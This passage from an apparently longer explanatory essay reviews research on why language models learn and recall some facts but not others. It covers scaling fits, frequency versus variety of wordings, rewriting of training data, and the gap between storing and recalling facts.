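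The gains are small in the first tier because even small models answer most of its questions, and small in the last two because even large open models answer few.

An audit found 89 questions with ambiguous names or other faults, and Li left them out of the results. Li then tested 201 models and fitted a line to the 93 open-weight ones whose size was known, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

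$$\text{accuracy} = 0.159 \log_{10} N + \text{constant}$$

Each tenfold increase in model size adds about 16 percentage points to accuracy, and size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). Li used models of different sizes to sort the questions and dropped those that a smaller model answered and a larger one missed, which produces some of this fit. Predicting each model from the other 92 gave almost the same fit, so the result doesn't depend on any single model, but this check doesn't remove the effect of the sorting.

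Two other results fit the capacity argument. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the weights for each token. Their total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active at one time, as expected if facts are stored across all the weights. Open models from 2026 were also about as accurate on these facts as models of the same size from 2023, although reasoning scores had risen sharply. Exposure alone is a slightly poor explanation for this, because newer models have generally trained on more text, in which many facts should have appeared more often.

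The questions about researchers come closest to testing knowledge of specialist papers. They ask for a computer scientist's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Li gives full credit only if the answer includes a verifiable detail, because a model could guess the subfield. Even a 1.6-trillion-parameter model could not reliably answer for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. The nitrogen paper, with twelve citations, would be typical of a researcher at that level.

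The best models got 22 to 28 percent of the tier 7 questions right, and a typical model got about 8 percent. Li attributes some of these correct answers to lucky or partly informed guesses, and nine of the questions turned out to be too easy for that tier.

The method gives only rough estimates of a model's size, with a 90 percent prediction interval that extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction. For example, GPT-5.5's score corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Above one trillion parameters, the fitted line is based on only two open models.

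The scoring adds further uncertainty. An earlier version subtracted points for wrong answers, but Li removed the penalty after two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, showed how strongly the estimates depended on it. The current version scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which lowers the scores of models that often decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of tier 5 questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent and scored much higher overall. Sonnet 4 may know just as much, so its score is better treated as a lower limit on its knowledge.

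### What the counts leave unexplained

Frequency only partly predicts which facts a model learns. The largest model that Gottesman and colleagues trained learned 8 percent of the facts that appeared 1 to 10 times, and forgot 5.2 percent of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. How the texts referred to people and things may also have mattered. Among the most frequent facts, those the model answered correctly came more often from passages that named both the subject and the answer, rather than using a pronoun or description for either.

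Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested the effect of co-occurrence by rerunning short stretches of training. They took OLMo 2 models back to a point just before the models had learned certain facts. In the next stretch of training data, they replaced every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, then trained the models on that stretch again. If those documents had been the only cause of learning, accuracy should have fallen to the level of always choosing the most common answer. It fell but stayed between 30.7 and 66.5 percentage points above that level.

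When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, the models learned nothing about the selected facts. This suggests that documents mentioning only one of the two also help models learn them. However, this test replaced between 17 and 44 percent of the documents, compared with less than 5 percent in the first test.

The result is weaker evidence against the frequency view for two reasons. Each rerun covered only 150 to 500 steps, so the models had already trained on earlier documents that could have stated the same facts. The models also chose from a list of possible answers, and some were easy to guess. For example, a model could infer from Fumihiko Maki's name that he is a citizen of Japan without having read it, but it would have no similar clue to the 38 percent figure.

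A different problem is that, in Li's results, models recognise researchers with similar citation counts very unequally. Citations and the h-index, another citation-based measure, together explained only about 35 percent of the variation in how many models recognised a researcher. Every model recognised Tri Dao, who has about 3,000 citations and is known for FlashAttention, a widely used method for making language models run faster, but only 18 percent of models recognised Dan Suciu, a database researcher with about 24,000 citations.

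Li suggests that whether a model learns a fact depends on how many texts state it and connect it with the right name. People write tutorials, blog posts and documentation that mention the author of a popular tool, while a well-cited paper may appear in little besides reference lists. Name ambiguity also seems to matter. At similar citation counts, models recognised researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with unusual names.

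This explanation would fit the frequency view, since citations would then be a poor proxy for popularity. But Li didn't count the texts, and without a count, one could explain almost any result by assuming a suitable frequency. The closer comparison of individual researchers covered only 20 people, and some of their citation counts belonged to someone else with the same name.

Li's questions about places and institutions give better support. For the most prominent ones, models gave the correct name 73 percent of the time but the correct founding year only 47 percent of the time. For the most obscure, the difference was 4 percentage points. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge without saying when it opened, so its fame helps models learn its name much more than its opening year.

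Document counts also combine repetition with variety. Repetition clearly has some effect of its own, since Lu and Zhang's model kept improving well past five exposures even though they used only five wordings for each kind of fact. But Chang and colleagues found that models forgot passages faster after identical repeats than after paraphrases, which the number of exposures alone would not predict.

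## The variety view: facts are learned when they are told in many ways

According to the variety view, a model trained many times on one text learns that text, but it learns the fact only by seeing it reworded. The Velmark coverage contains many rewordings, while the nitrogen result has hardly any. Famous facts appear both more often and in more wordings, so a test of this view has to show the model every fact the same number of times and vary only the amount of rewording.

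### The synthetic biographies

Most later work starts from an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and city of work. Each biography stated these six facts in six sentences, and each sentence had its own set of about 50 possible templates. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on only these biographies. Then they fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. The fine-tuning showed the model what kind of answer each question required without revealing any test answers.

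With one biography per person, the model learned the texts almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the start of a fact, it predicted the next token correctly more than 99 percent of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly, so it had encoded nearly all the facts but could recall few of them. A larger model with 682 million parameters failed in the same way, even after processing each biography about 1,350 times.

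Allen-Zhu and Li then used several biographies for each person but kept training at 80,000 steps, or about 540 exposures per person. With one biography, the model processed the same text about 540 times, while with five it processed each version about 108 times.

| Texts about each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7 percent |
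| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4 percent |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70 percent |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41 percent |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6 percent |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their words. An invented biography in the same style shows why order matters so much:

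> Mara Oldenquist was born on May 4, 1971. She grew up in Tarn. She studied at Hollis University. Her subject was geology. She worked for Brandt Mining. She was based in Corrow.

By the time the model has to predict "Brandt Mining", it has seen the name, birth date, home town, university and subject. Probably only one person in the data was born on that day and studied geology at Hollis, so those details identify the employer as well as the name does. Training favours any combination of clues that makes the next word more probable, and the one the model learns to use may leave out the name. If it does, the question "Which company did Mara Oldenquist work for?" gives the model only a clue it doesn't use. If another version begins "Mara Oldenquist built her career at Brandt Mining", the name is the only clue available, so the model has to link the employer to it.

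Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by looking inside the trained models. They froze a model's weights, fed it a biography, and trained a simple classifier to predict the later facts from the model's internal state at different points in the text. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2 percent of the time, hardly better than always guessing the most common one, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100 percent. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, accuracy was almost 100 percent before any of the six facts had appeared. In a second test, the model received only a person's name, and the classifier did well on the same models that had answered the questions well.

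Birth dates, the exception among the six facts, fit this explanation too. With one biography per person, the model got 33 percent of them right, far more than its average, and the birth date was the fact that always came straight after the name.

The nitrogen abstract has the same weakness as the single biography. The number 38 always follows the same sentences about the bacterium and the method, so a model could learn to produce it after those sentences without linking it to *tavR*.

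### Two ways around the need for rewordings

Rewording one person's biography can help a model recall facts about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and left the original people with one biography each, its sentences in random order. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Its accuracy on the other people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their own biographies had not changed. With more natural biographies, written by a language model, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 76.3 percent.

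Training on the celebrities' biographies seems to have taught the model a general habit of storing facts with names. The habit carried over best when the two groups' biographies had the same format. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrities' biographies with Wikipedia articles and books, the model's English improved, but it still recalled biographical facts poorly.

The celebrity effect is an important objection to the strict version of the variety view, which holds that each fact needs its own rewordings. Real training data includes many well-covered papers as well as obscure ones. A large model could learn from the well-covered papers how to link a result to a gene, and might then do the same for a result that was worded only one way. A score as low as 9.7 percent is therefore unlikely in a model trained on the whole web, though nobody has shown how far the celebrity effect extends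 from biographies to research papers.

Training on questions can also take the place of rewordings. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start, and the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. But questions and answers made up 80 percent of the training text in that run. The model learned facts first from the answers and only later from the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who studies to pass the test.

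### Repetition and rewording in larger models

The biography models were trained from scratch on biographies alone. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that had already been through ordinary training. One of the facts was "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". Some models trained on the same statement over and over, in two fixed formats. Others trained on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with what one would normally expect.

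The test questions asked the models to use the fact as well as state it. One question asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted an answer that only restated the fact. After training on the repeated statement, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict than under lenient grading, so they could often state the fact but not use it. After training on varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

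O'Neill and colleagues then tested whether the repeated statement needed more training. Increasing the training from 24 steps to 192 did not consistently improve results on questions that required using the fact. They also trained models for 192 steps on 24 different restatements and recall questions, without worked consequences. That alone reduced the difference between the two gradings from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the fact in different forms, and the models could work out the consequences without being trained on them.

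Varying the examples of a fact did less to protect it from later forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts in succession. It correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts when each fact was taught as a repeated statement, and 46 percent when each was taught with varied examples. A follow-up separately varied the training of the first fact and that of the ten facts after it. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the first one by 37.6 points. Using them for the first fact itself changed its accuracy by −2.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

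So rewording Toran's victory many times may make the fact easier for a model to use without making it last longer. Chang and colleagues found that models forgot more slowly after training on paraphrases, which suggests otherwise, but the experiments are hard to compare. O'Neill and colleagues taught one fact at a time, in short bursts that also damaged the models' general abilities, whereas Chang and colleagues mixed their passages into ordinary training text. Repeating one statement also changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes may cause more forgetting regardless of the text's content.

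### Paraphrases and auxiliary views

Research papers are harder to learn than one-sentence facts because their results depend on one another and on background knowledge. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* tested this with 36 documents: twelve computer science papers, twelve US appeals court opinions and twelve medical case reports. All were newer than the training data of the OLMo 2 models in the experiment, and a search of that data found no trace of them.

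The researchers compared two kinds of rewording, paraphrases and what they call auxiliary views. A paraphrase rewords the document paragraph by paragraph. An auxiliary view explains the same content in a different kind of text, such as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a forum question with its answer. Language models wrote both kinds. In each run, the researchers added the chosen texts to 100 consecutive training steps. The number of tokens was the same in every condition, so more auxiliary views meant fewer copies of the original.

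The results below are the percentages of multiple-choice questions that a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly. They come from the run closest to real pretraining, in which the model continued its original training with its original settings.

| Added text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions that follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| The document, repeated | 37.2 | 42.1 |
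| The document and nine paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| The document, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

Paraphrases made almost no difference here, but auxiliary views helped, even on facts that the original document states outright. The views contained 33 percent of the exact answer phrases, compared with 70 percent for the document, so they didn't help simply by repeating the answers. But the model trained only on views was worse than the others at completing sentences close to the document's own wording, so a tester who used only cloze questions would conclude that it had learned the least.

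After 100 steps of concentrated training on these documents, the best condition scored only 8 points higher on stated facts than no training at all. Auxiliary views helped a model with a billion parameters only a little, and the advantage grew with size up to 32 billion, the largest model tested. A repeat of the comparison using views that people had written on the open web showed a similar pattern, but it covered only two documents.

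They also asked whether the views worked because a more capable model had written them. They compared eleven set-ups for generating the views, and the model that knew least about the subjects beforehand produced the most useful ones. The amount of text a generator wrote predicted the usefulness of its views better than its capability did. The total number of tokens was fixed, so text from a generator that wrote more was repeated less, which again suggests that the views worked because they were varied.

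These experiments may also explain why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrases. A batch is the set of texts that a model processes before each update to its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of about 49,000 tokens and found large gains. Chang and colleagues used batches of about 4.2 million tokens, and *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* describes their paraphrases as making factual learning worse. In small batches, repeated copies of one document can lead the model to memorise its exact words, and paraphrases prevent this. Large batches contain so much other text that repetition does less harm, so paraphrases help less. Developers of large models generally use large batches, so they should expect smaller gains from paraphrases than the biography results suggest.

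### When variety slows learning

Variety also has a downside, which is easiest to see in very small models. *Facts in Stats* replaces language with strings of 50 tokens. Each of the 100 facts is a pair of tokens that belong together, and each of the ten contexts is a pattern for the rest of the string. Each fact appears in one to nine contexts. Every fact appears about equally often, so the runs differ only in which facts appear in which contexts.

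The researchers then tested the facts in contexts where the model had never seen them. Models that had seen each fact in only one or two contexts often failed entirely, though they still completed the same facts perfectly in familiar contexts. More training didn't help in most set-ups. It did help when the two tokens always appeared in the same positions, which gave the model another way to find them.

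Models that saw each fact in nearly every context learned more slowly but eventually did best. After about 3,000 steps, models that saw each fact in a moderate number of contexts were the most accurate. The researchers conclude that the best amount of variety depends on how long the model trains.

Similarly, with the real documents, models early in training learned stated facts faster from the repeated original than from a mix that included auxiliary views, but the mix overtook it later. Rewording might therefore help little with a fact the model sees only a few times, and could even make it harder to learn. If the model saw the nitrogen result five times in five completely different wordings, it might forget the first before connecting them.

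### How developers use rewriting

Some developers now rewrite their training data instead of repeating it. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives one of the clearest comparisons. (The model has no connection with K2-V2.) The team trained on Wikipedia text in three ways and tested each result on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI:

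- Ten passes over the original text gave 23.76 percent accuracy.
- Ten passes over one rewritten version gave 27.39 percent.
- One pass over each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.94 percent.

In each case the model processed the content ten times. Repeating a single rewritten version produced 3.63 of the 5.18 points of improvement, and using ten different versions added the remaining 1.55. The rewriter may have stated facts more clearly than Wikipedia does, for example by replacing pronouns with names, which would help even without variety. The figures are therefore stronger evidence that rewriting helps than that variety is the reason it does.

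The team prompted for different styles and perspectives and checked the rewritten text against the original. It also turned mathematical documents into something like study notes, which are closer to auxiliary views than to paraphrases. The team was more cautious with the final model than in the test, rewriting its knowledge texts no more than twice, according to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025).

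A rewriter can also lose facts. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) trained a billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages, rewarding it for quality and for staying close to the original in meaning, structure and length. The rewrites kept about 95 percent of the original's main points. Compared with earlier methods, which prompted a larger model to rewrite the page, the trained model reduced the share of omitted points by up to 92 percent. Omissions are a particular danger for specialist results. For example, shortening the nitrogen abstract to "*tavR* affects nitrogen fixation" provides another wording but leaves out the 38 percent figure.

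Yu and Xiong then trained models with 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters on either good web pages alone or an equal mix of good and rewritten pages, with the same amount of training. The mix raised average scores on 22 general tasks by 3.7 to 14.5 percent. On tasks that test knowledge of the world, the largest model's score rose only from 0.365 to between 0.372 and 0.378, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of this gain may have come from new material, because the rewritten pages included some whose original versions the quality filter had rejected.

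Both teams rewrote general sources, one using Wikipedia and the other web pages. This adds more versions of facts that already have plenty, and could widen the gap between famous events and specialist papers. K2-V2's added questions and answers had the same bias. A developer could instead rewrite papers first. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend this for rare but important material, and *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* recommends it for new science, which has few existing explanations. Outsiders generally can't tell which papers, if any, the developers of closed models have rewritten.

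### Variety or frequency?

At equal budgets, the advantage of varied text is 87 percentage points in the synthetic biographies, about 5 in the Kimi K2 comparison, and 5 on stated facts in the run closest to real pretraining. These tests differ in too many ways to compare exactly, but the effect is clearly much larger when a model trains only on the facts in question. Such a model can't learn from other text that facts belong with names.

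The first obstacle for the nitrogen paper is probably frequency. The biography models had memorised the texts after hundreds of exposures to each person, and rewording determined whether they could use what they had stored. Lu and Zhang's small model had only a handful of exposures to each fact and rarely stored it, even though the wording varied. None of these experiments gave a large model exactly five exposures to a fact and varied only the wording, so the point at which variety starts to help a specialist result is unknown.

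A developer who rewrites a paper ten times increases both the variety of wordings and the number of exposures. The model sees the paper's facts ten more times, and deduplication is less likely to remove rewrites than exact copies. A better score after rewriting is therefore not evidence for the variety view unless the developer also tries repeating the original the same number of times. Researchers with a searchable corpus could run another fair test by choosing facts that appear in equal numbers of documents, then comparing how well the model knows those with nearly identical wordings and those with very different ones.

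Some rewordings, such as translations, can add almost nothing. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* measures how much seeing a fact in one language helps a model answer questions about it in another. In a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, it helped 0.9 percent as much as seeing the fact in the language of the question. The figure was 1.9 percent for English and Russian, and 5.9 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model. The main cause seems to be that the languages use different tokens. A model trained on two copies of English with separate sets of tokens transferred nothing between them.

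Allen-Zhu and Li, by contrast, raised accuracy from 9.7 to about 40 percent by adding French translations. French and English share an alphabet, and a French biography would probably keep the names of people and companies unchanged, so the tokens that mattered would often be the same. Arabic and Russian articles about Toran may therefore help a model much less with an English question than you would expect from their number.

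### What news coverage adds and citations leave out

A paper that cites the nitrogen preprint in passing might say that "several genes, including *tavR*, influence nitrogen fixation". That sentence gives the model another example of the link between the gene and the process, but not of the 38 percent figure. Even the three papers that repeat the figure would probably word it in much the same way, with the gene first and the number last.

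News articles present the Velmark result in many ways. A profile starts with Toran's childhood and reaches the vote near the end, while an analysis might begin with the 52.4 percent and compare it with earlier elections. Readers' guides include the question "Who won, and by how much?" followed by a one-sentence answer. This variety resembles the shuffled order and added questions that helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models most, and the forum answers that worked as auxiliary views.

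Journalists also explain how Velmark elects its president and what the result means for taxes or the governing coalition. The evidence that this material helps a model learn the 52.4 percent is weaker. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, restatements and recall questions gave most of the benefit without any text about consequences. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* tested background by adding either textbook chapters on prerequisites or the earlier works that a document cites. Each helped when added to the document and its paraphrases, but for the same number of tokens, neither was consistently better than using more of the document and its paraphrases. Background seems to be more useful for drawing conclusions from a result than for remembering it.

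A few papers, like elections, are described in many different ways. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* gives the example of "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current language models, which people have since explained in many tutorials, blog posts and forum answers. A model's knowledge of papers like this one is weak evidence that it has learned the results of a preprint that only twelve other papers mention.

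## The recall view: rare facts are stored but hard to bring out

On the recall view, the 38 percent figure may be in a model's weights even though the model can't produce it when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li's small single-biography model was an extreme case. The strongest evidence that leading commercial models have a similar problem comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. In their title, "empty shelves" are facts a model never stored, and "lost keys" are stored facts it can't recall.

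### How the tests separate storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues treat a fact as a statement that links a subject and an object, in the order a source document mentions them. In their main example, the rock band Oasis (the subject) played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (the object).

A model answers each question *q* eight times, and a second language model marks the responses. If *c* responses are correct and *i* are incorrect, the model's grade on the question is

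$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

Refusals and answers too vague to mark don't count. Each fact *f* has a set $E_f$ of two tasks that supply its original context and a set $Q_f$ of four ordinary questions. The two definitions are

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

A model encodes a fact if it gets at least one of the two context tasks right more than half the time. It knows the fact if it gets every one of the four ordinary questions right more than half the time. It recalls the fact if it both encodes and knows it.

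The table shows results for the Oasis fact on each of these tasks. The tasks are from the paper, but the numbers of correct responses are invented. "Thinking" means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Task | What the model receives | Correct without thinking | Correct with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article up to "14 August 1991 at" | 7 of 8 | Not used |
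| Question in context | The same text, with a question in place of the last sentence | 8 of 8 | Not used |
| Direct question | "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Direct question, reworded | "Where was Oasis's first show?" | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Reverse question | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Reverse question, reworded | "Who played their first show at the Boardwalk club?" | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

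This model encodes the fact but doesn't count as knowing it without thinking, because it fails both reverse questions. With thinking, it passes all four. Calderon and colleagues don't allow thinking on the two context tasks, because a model that reasons might work out the answer instead of reproducing it.

### Results for 13 models

Calderon and colleagues built their benchmark, WikiProfile, by sampling 10,000 Wikipedia pages and having Gemini 2.5 Pro select facts and write questions about them. The software checked the questions against Google Search and dropped a fact if any of its questions had more than one right answer, which left 2,150 facts. Each fact has the six tasks above and a multiple-choice version of the four ordinary questions. The 13 models, all from Google or OpenAI, produced about 4.5 million responses.

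Each fact then falls into one of five profiles for each model. The last three columns show the percentage of facts in each profile.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
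| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model failed to encode fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion, while the share it encoded but failed to recall rose from 13 to 32 percent.

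Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most visited fifth of pages with facts from the least visited fifth. GPT-5 encoded 98.4 percent of the popular facts and 90.7 percent of the rare ones. It directly recalled 77.8 percent of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 52.9 percent of the rare facts it had encoded. According to the paper's introduction, the recall gap is often above 25 points, but the figures for five leading models range from 19.5 to 24.9.

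Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all facts that GPT-5 directly recalled, which was about 77 percent for popular facts and 48 percent for rare ones. That 29-point difference would have shrunk by only 4 points if GPT-5 had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, but by 23 points if it had recalled the rare facts it did encode as reliably as the popular ones.

Frequency or variety could still be the underlying cause. Popular facts probably appear in more texts and in more wordings, and either difference could make a stored fact easier to recall.

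### Reverse questions and recognition

Text that says "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" trains a model to produce the club after the band, but not the band after the club. Berglund and colleagues documented the resulting weakness, known as the reversal curse, in 2024. Similarly, the nitrogen abstract always names *tavR* before the 38 percent, so a model might answer "How much does deleting *tavR* reduce nitrogen fixation?" but fail to say which gene's deletion reduces it by 38 percent.

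Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Multiple choice gave a different result. In that format the model sees the right answer beside three plausible alternatives, so it only has to recognise it. These are GPT-5's results on facts it had encoded, without thinking:

| | Direct questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 83.0 percent | 74.0 percent |
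| Multiple choice | 86.0 percent | 90.7 percent |

The options added 3 points on direct questions and 17 on reverse ones. If they had only made guessing easier, they should have helped with both kinds by similar amounts, although the wrong options may also have been easier to reject on the reverse questions.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a problem of recall, and that models hold the link in both directions. A simpler possibility is that, once "Oasis" appears among the options, the model uses only the link it learned from the band to the club to check whether that option fits. The fact is stored in either case, but success in multiple choice doesn't show that the model has a separate link from the club back to the band.

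Rewording the questions made much less difference than reversing them. Success rates did not differ significantly in any of 104 statistical comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and more natural versions. A model could still answer one wording correctly and fail the other on particular facts, as long as the failures on each wording balanced out.

### What thinking recovers

The models designed to think before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but not directly recalled, compared with only about 5 to 20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall of rare encoded facts from 53 to 79 percent and of popular ones from 78 to 94 percent, which narrowed the gap from 25 points to about 15. The gap between direct and reverse questions fell from 9 points to 2.

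Calderon and colleagues consider three ways in which thinking might help a model say where Oasis first played:

- It might make the answers more varied, so that two of the eight happen to be right. Two correct answers would not be enough to pass the test.
- The model might infer the answer from other facts, such as that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.
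- By writing out what it can recall of the band's early history, the model might recreate something like the original context, which then brings out the stored answer.

Calderon and colleagues favour the third explanation, because thinking helped much more with encoded facts and because answering these questions doesn't require a chain of reasoning. They compare the effect to having a word on the tip of your tongue.

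Prompting and training can also help models recall facts they have stored. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a short cue in the prompt raised the recall of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of factual questions. The cue didn't help on mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, improved recall more than fine-tuning on the model's own successful reasoning did.

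When someone checks whether a model knows the nitrogen paper before asking it to predict the result, the model might fail a plain question with thinking switched off and then recall the 38 percent while reasoning about the prediction. The prediction task may make recall more likely, because its description of the experiment resembles the paper's abstract.

### Recall in scientific problem solving

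Unlike the Oasis questions, a scientific problem usually doesn't specify which fact to look for, so the model also has to work out which of its stored facts are relevant. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, using a method they call KRUX. They had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, work through science questions and then extracted general facts from its reasoning, leaving out the answers and any details of the questions. They gave these facts to smaller models along with the same questions.

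On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the facts raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 35 to 47 percent and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 28 to 44 percent. Both did better than versions that had trained on long worked reasoning but didn't receive the facts. Facts extracted from the small models' own reasoning made no significant difference.

As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show whether the small models lacked the facts or failed to recall them. To find out, they tested versions of both models trained further on about 462,000 mathematics problems with worked reasoning, and on no science. These versions did better on GPQA, at 39 and 36 percent. Li and colleagues extracted facts from these versions' reasoning and wrote quiz questions about each one. On the facts drawn from GPQA, the original Qwen model got 72 percent right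 and the mathematics-trained version 73. The Llama models got 71 and 69. The extra training therefore seems to have added little or no scientific knowledge.

Yet the same facts helped the original models when Li and colleagues put them in the prompt. On part of MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, Qwen scored 59 percent with facts from its own reasoning and 64 percent with facts from the mathematics-trained version. Qwen could already state most of the facts from the mathematics-trained version when asked about them directly, but it hadn't produced them while reasoning through the exam questions.

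Some of the gain may have come from the choice of facts, since seeing which facts are relevant helps a model solve the problem. The facts were also general definitions and mechanisms, the kind that textbooks and many other texts repeat. The study is good evidence that small models underuse common scientific knowledge, but much weaker evidence that they have stored the results of individual papers.

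### Inferring the answer from the context

A model might pass a context task without having stored the fact, by inferring the answer from the preceding text, which is at least 30 words long. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing Gemini to reject facts that are easy to guess, such as the country after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg". Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14 percent of the facts from the same passages, so most of the answers can't be obvious from the text alone.

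But a stronger model can infer more. The instructions' example of a suitable fact is about the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens. The model is given a passage describing the stadium's refurbishment and has to complete the statement that it hosted the ceremonies of "the first modern Olympics". A model that knows where those games took place could get this right without having learned anything about the stadium. Numbers and dates are usually harder to infer, but they are the answers to only about 8 percent of the WikiProfile facts. Completing the nitrogen abstract with "38" would be better evidence that a model has stored the fact than completing most of these passages.

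The same problem affects the results on thinking. If a model can infer a fact from related knowledge when it has the passage, it may also be able to infer it without the passage by recalling that knowledge while it thinks. Facts that it can't complete even with the passage are probably harder to infer. Thinking would then help more with "encoded" facts even if the model had never stored some of them. Researchers could measure how often models infer facts they haven't stored by giving them passages about events after their training cutoffs and counting how many they complete correctly.

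### One success out of two, four out of four

The definitions make it easier for a model to count as encoding a fact than as knowing it. Suppose a model has a 94 percent chance of passing any task about a popular fact and an 85 percent chance for a rare fact, whether or not the task supplies the context. If the outcomes are independent, the model will pass at least one of two context tasks for 99.6 percent of popular facts and 97.8 percent of rare ones. It will pass all four ordinary questions for 78 percent of popular facts and 52 percent of rare ones. These last two figures are almost the same as GPT-5's recall rates, although this imaginary model is just as likely to pass an ordinary question as a context task.

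A model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others, so the calculation, which assumes independent outcomes, exaggerates the effect. Some of the reported gap probably still comes from the counting rule.

Calderon and colleagues say the asymmetry is deliberate. They argue that one correct reproduction is enough to show that the model stored the fact, while real knowledge should survive changes in wording and direction. They also tried other thresholds and found that the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when the required grade rose from 0.5 to 0.99. This shows that the models could reproduce the facts consistently, but it doesn't test the difference between passing one task and passing four.

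The reverse questions account for much of the gap. GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions for about 35 percent of the facts it had encoded, but failed a direct question for only 17 percent. An evaluator who only needs to know whether a model can state a paper's result should therefore expect a smaller recall problem than the headline figures indicate. This objection applies less to the gains from thinking, because the model has to pass the same four questions with and without it.

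### Rare facts on Wikipedia

Even the least visited pages in WikiProfile are Wikipedia articles, and only about an eighth of the sampled pages were about science. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to favour it in training, and they limit their finding of near-complete encoding to this benchmark. The nitrogen result has no Wikipedia article and appeared in training at most five times. Lu and Zhang's small model rarely stored facts that appeared so few times in its training data, so a 91 percent encoding rate for rare Wikipedia facts is weak evidence that a model has encoded a preprint's result.

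Calderon and colleagues measured popularity by page views, and they expect a direct count of texts to show an even stronger pattern. That count might also reveal more encoding failures among the rarest facts, and a much larger map of what models don't know suggests that some knowledge is missing. Li asked models only ordinary questions about little-cited researchers and did not test whether they could complete the facts in context, so the answers can't show whether the models lacked the facts or failed to recall them. For specialist results, the comparison has to use research papers themselves.

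## Is the missing knowledge absent or out of reach?

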